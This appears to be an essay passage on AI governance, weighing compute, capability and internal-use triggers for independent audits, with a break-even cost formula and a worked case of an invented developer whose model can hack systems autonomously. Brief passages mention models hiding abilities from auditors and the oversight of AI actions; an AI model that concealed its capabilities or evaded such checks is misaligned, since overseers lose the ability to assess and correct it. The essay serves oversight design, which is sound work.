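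Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June. It expects the change to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers and help well-funded ones. He said it was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since the gap is less than tenfold for many frontier Claude models. The concern about cost is fair, but Anthropic's proposal would exempt small firms.

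Measuring compute also depends on the developer, because companies usually keep the figure secret. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, for example, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for what is probably Mythos 5, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this. A regulator would need records from data centres or an auditor with access to the training logs. A fixed threshold also tempts companies to stop just short of it, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports this worry about both of SB 53's thresholds.

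#### Measured capability

A trigger based on capability tracks the danger more closely. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on progress. Loss is easy to compare within one company, but it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A trigger based on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 alike. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

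Companies could also manipulate a trigger based on pre-training loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Auditors may therefore have to be involved before the trigger can be used to decide whether they are needed.

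Outsiders compile other scores, such as Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. No developer controls how that index is calculated. But outsiders can't score a model they have never seen, and an index of general ability can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Determining that still requires tests in the specific field, run by someone without a stake in the result.

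Caputo and colleagues want tiers to reflect expected harm, which depends not only on a model's capability but also on who can use it and how well defended their targets are. For example, a hacking model is less dangerous in a locked test environment than on the open internet. But tiers based on expected harm give the developer more to dispute. It seems safer to choose the assessor based on the model's capability, and to have the assessor consider the safeguards when judging the risk.

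#### Distance from the state of the art and company size

A rule could instead apply to any developer within a few months of the leading model. The threshold would never need updating, and the rule would direct scarce auditors to the newest systems. But, like Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI, it could stop covering a model that was still dangerous. The gap is also hard to measure, because whether a developer is three months behind depends on the benchmark used.

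Company size is easier to verify from accounts and identifies firms that can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with generous investors could build a frontier model without any revenue. Spending on training, which ARI uses together with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would identify that laboratory more reliably than revenue would.

#### Internal use

Outside assessment should not wait for a model's release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts from Kaplan that include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. In those charts, the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If outside assessment began at release, no independent assessor would have to examine the company's most capable model.

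Existing rules only partly cover internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review a model before "extensive" internal use, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), but they can do the review themselves. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Anthropic makes that determination itself, and the model may already have been in use for weeks.

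A better trigger would be an event that leaves a record, such as the first time a model can act on company systems without a person approving each step. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company allocates its compute, and having outside evaluators verify the figures. ARI would require quarterly reports on similar measures, and another within four business days of a material change. An assessor could use either source to decide when to start a review, even if no test had yet placed the model in a higher tier.

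### Where existing rules and proposals begin

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frameworks for frontier AI agree more on methods than on scope. In the table below, "same point" means that a level of independence begins at the trigger given under internal review.

| Rule or proposal | Internal review | Veto power | Third-party assessment | Government control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Not required | Same point, with exemptions | Power to restrict or recall; no licence |
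| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Not required | Not required | No power to block a release |
| White House accord | The signatories' frontier models | Not required | Same point | None |
| Anthropic's own policy | All released models and some internal ones | Same point, if the responsible officer can refuse | Automated-research threshold and heavy redaction, or at the trust's request | None |
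| Anthropic's proposals for federal law | 10²⁵ operations and a large company | Not required | Same point | A court can block a model that poses an imminent risk |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Limited audit within a year of the state of the art; deeper audit for the leaders | None |
| ARI's blueprint | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on training | Work halts while a safeguard is in dispute | Later, when enough accredited firms exist | Government examination at the same point; emergency halt |
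| Aguirre's scheme | Not specified | Not specified | Strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Approval before deployment from there; before training too if strong in all three |
| MONITOR Act | Not specified | Not specified | Every advanced model | Every advanced model needs approval |

Most of these set a single threshold, below which a developer owes nothing and above which it owes everything the rule contains. Only Brundage and colleagues and Aguirre clearly make the outside check stricter as systems advance. The veto column is nearly empty, although giving a veto to a team that already works for the developer costs far less than building a regulator.

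### When a stronger rung is worth its cost

A stronger rung is worth having if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious fault, L the loss if nobody corrects it, and Δq the added chance that someone finds the fault, reports it and acts on it. If C is the cost of the stronger rung, including delay, it pays when:

p × L × Δq > C

Suppose that moving up a rung costs $100 million, mostly in delay, and raises the chance of a remedy by 30 percentage points (Δq = 0.3). If p is 2%, the loss must exceed about $17 billion. If p is 0.1%, it must exceed $333 billion. A cheaper step pays much sooner. In the invented figures used earlier, adding an outside auditor to an internal team with a veto raised the share of faults remedied from 68% to 79%. If that audit costs $3 million and delays nothing, the limits are far lower:

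| Stronger rung | Loss needed if p = 2% | Loss needed if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Audit at $3 million, Δq = 0.11 | $1.4 billion | $27 billion |
| Audit or licence with long delay at $100 million, Δq = 0.3 | $17 billion | $333 billion |

The figures are invented, but the ordering is fairly robust. An audit that runs alongside other work should begin at a lower tier than one that delays a release, and a licence that delays every release should begin last.

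People who accept this formula can still disagree about where to start, because nobody knows p. Suppose developers have released 60 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with any risk up to about 5% per model (3 / 60), so we can't use it to tell whether the risk is 2% or 0.1%. Later models also differ from earlier ones, and developers hold the best evidence about them. People can therefore disagree about how much weight to give the clean record and how much to give the faults that outsiders keep finding.

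The loss is just as uncertain. American government analysts value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a disaster that killed 10,000 people would count as a $130 billion loss. COVID-19, the comparison in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, caused about seven million reported deaths, or some $90 trillion on the same basis. With a loss that large, even the $100 million rung is worth its cost if p exceeds about one in 270,000. Critics can reasonably reply that a large enough imagined disaster would justify any precaution. They may also say that only part of the loss should be attributed to the model if people could get the same help from a rival model.

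Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good candidate for quantifying risk, because small attacks will probably come before large ones and organisations already report incidents. For loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary enormously, they would use written scenarios when numerical estimates have unacceptably large errors. A regulator could therefore set the cyber threshold partly by calculation, but would have to defend the other thresholds as judgments.

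The formula also gives a reason not to leave the choice to developers, even honest ones. Suppose a fault would cause $100 billion of damage, with the company paying $10 billion of it. With p at 2% and Δq at 0.3, the rung that costs $100 million saves the public $600 million on average but saves the company only $60 million, so a company that looked only at its own losses would decline it.

### Starting early or late

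The main reason to start early is that institutions take a long time to build. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time, or nearly sixfold at half that pace. A regulator designed for this year's models would start work when models were much more capable, so legislators have to create each institution at least one tier before they expect to need it.

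Starting a tier early also lets assessors make mistakes while the consequences are small. For example, two teams could audit the same moderately capable model without sharing their findings with each other. If they disagreed badly, the public would learn that audits can be unreliable before anyone depended on one to stop a biological weapon.

ARI would build capacity in stages. Since no healthy market of auditors exists, government examiners would do all the work at first. Once the regulator certified that a given field, such as cybersecurity, had enough accredited firms, each developer would need one examination by the government and another by a firm of its choice. In the last stage, the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign a second. The government would do a share of examinations throughout, so it could check the firms' work and take over if the market failed.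 This order is sensible because examinations could start before a profession of auditors exists. But it requires the government to hire people it has so far struggled to attract.

The case for waiting is that early rules may be ineffective and hard to remove, but acting too late may leave people exposed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. SB 53 addresses it by requiring companies to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The Reason Foundation worries that such reporting could become a formality. An audit without good standards could also become a formality, and it would certify a bad model.

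Starting early also leaves fewer assessors for each developer. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months. Two such exercises a year would take the equivalent of four full-time assessors per developer, or 24 for six developers. If a low threshold brought in 30 developers, they would need 120 assessors, and the extra assessors would do more good at the original six because most of the other 24 companies would have less dangerous models.

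These objections are much stronger against some levels of independence than others. A company can give its safety team a veto this week and change the terms next year. A short outside test to confirm a model's tier requires little commitment. A licensing agency is harder to undo, so it is better to pass the law early but delay applying it. The statute could establish the agency, its criteria and its staff, but require licences only for a tier that no model has reached. ARI's blueprint would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would limit the damage if the original design were poor.

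### Capability or difficulty of checking

A rival view is that independence should depend on how hard a claim is to check rather than on how capable the model is. If a developer claims that its classifier blocks 99% of a published set of dangerous requests, anyone with access can rerun the test, so it hardly matters who ran it first, however capable the model is. A claim that a model is not deliberately hiding its abilities is harder to check. Readers have to rely on the assessor's judgment, so they need to know that the assessor had no reason to bias it.

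This has some precedent. IEC 61508 favours the more independent assessor when a design is new or complex. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues would involve public bodies when claims are expensive to verify, and ARI reserves judgments of adequacy for the government.

On its own, though, the rival view would assign the most independent assessors to questions that are hard to check but harmless. For example, it is very hard to check whether a small model has a consistent personality, and almost nothing depends on the answer. The break-even formula can account for both capability and difficulty of checking. Capability mostly affects L, and difficulty of checking affects Δq, because an independent assessor adds most when the only other evidence is the developer's word.

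That stops holding when a claim is so hard to check that outsiders can't do it either, because their independence then adds little and Δq falls towards zero. The right response in that case is a larger safety margin or no release, rather than a more distinguished auditor. For claims that outsiders can check, the point at which a rung begins should depend on capability, and the assessor should use difficulty to choose which claims to spend time on.

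### An imaginary developer

Suppose a company called Tern trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Tern has $200 million in revenue and spends $600 million a year on research, including $150 million on training. Its engineers have used the model as a coding agent for six weeks, and release is three months away. A routine internal test then shows that the model can break into well-defended systems without human help. That ability meets the threshold for dangerous cyber capability in Tern's own policy.

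Hardly any of the rules and proposals would bring in an outside assessor at this point. Tern is below both of SB 53's thresholds. ARI's blueprint covers cyber capability and internal use, but Tern's training run is too small to qualify. The EU's presumption covers a run of this size, but the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that providers put on the European market. Anthropic's proposal for large developers has a low enough compute threshold, but Tern is too small a company. Copying Anthropic's own policy wouldn't bring in an assessor either, because none of its four thresholds is for cyber capability.

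If the ladder had begun at internal use, an outsider would have assessed Tern earlier. A low compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, with no exemption for size, would have required a short independent test before engineers gave the model access to company systems. The test would cost about $300,000 at the low end of the estimated range for a limited audit, which is little for a firm that spends $150 million on training. If that test had missed the danger, the later result would still have started the next steps.

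The head of safety would first use the veto to stop internal use, except for tests in an isolated environment. Tern would presume that the model belonged in the higher tier and notify the regulator within four business days. Its engineers might object, perhaps rightly, that the test was unrealistic, but the restriction would stay while an assessor whom Tern had not chosen repeated the test on private targets. A fixed two-week deadline would limit the length of the dispute.

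Suppose the two-week halt costs Tern $20 million and the outside assessment costs $2 million. If the chance of a serious fault is 5% and the assessment raises the chance of a remedy by 30 percentage points, the $22 million is worth spending when an unremedied fault would cost more than about $1.5 billion. A capable hacking agent with internet access could plausibly do that much damage.

If the assessor finds that the model is less capable than Tern feared, the engineers get it back. If the assessor confirms the result, Tern needs a full audit of its monitoring and security before it resumes internal use, and another check before release. The audit must also cover the preceding six weeks, because the model had access to company systems before anyone knew what it could do.

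Whether Tern should also need a licence depends on how it plans to release the model. Suppose a licence would add $150 million in delay costs and raise the chance of a remedy by a further 10 percentage points. At the same 5% risk, the licence is worth its cost only if the loss would exceed $30 billion. Tern could probably switch off a hosted service before the damage grew that large, but it could not recall published weights.
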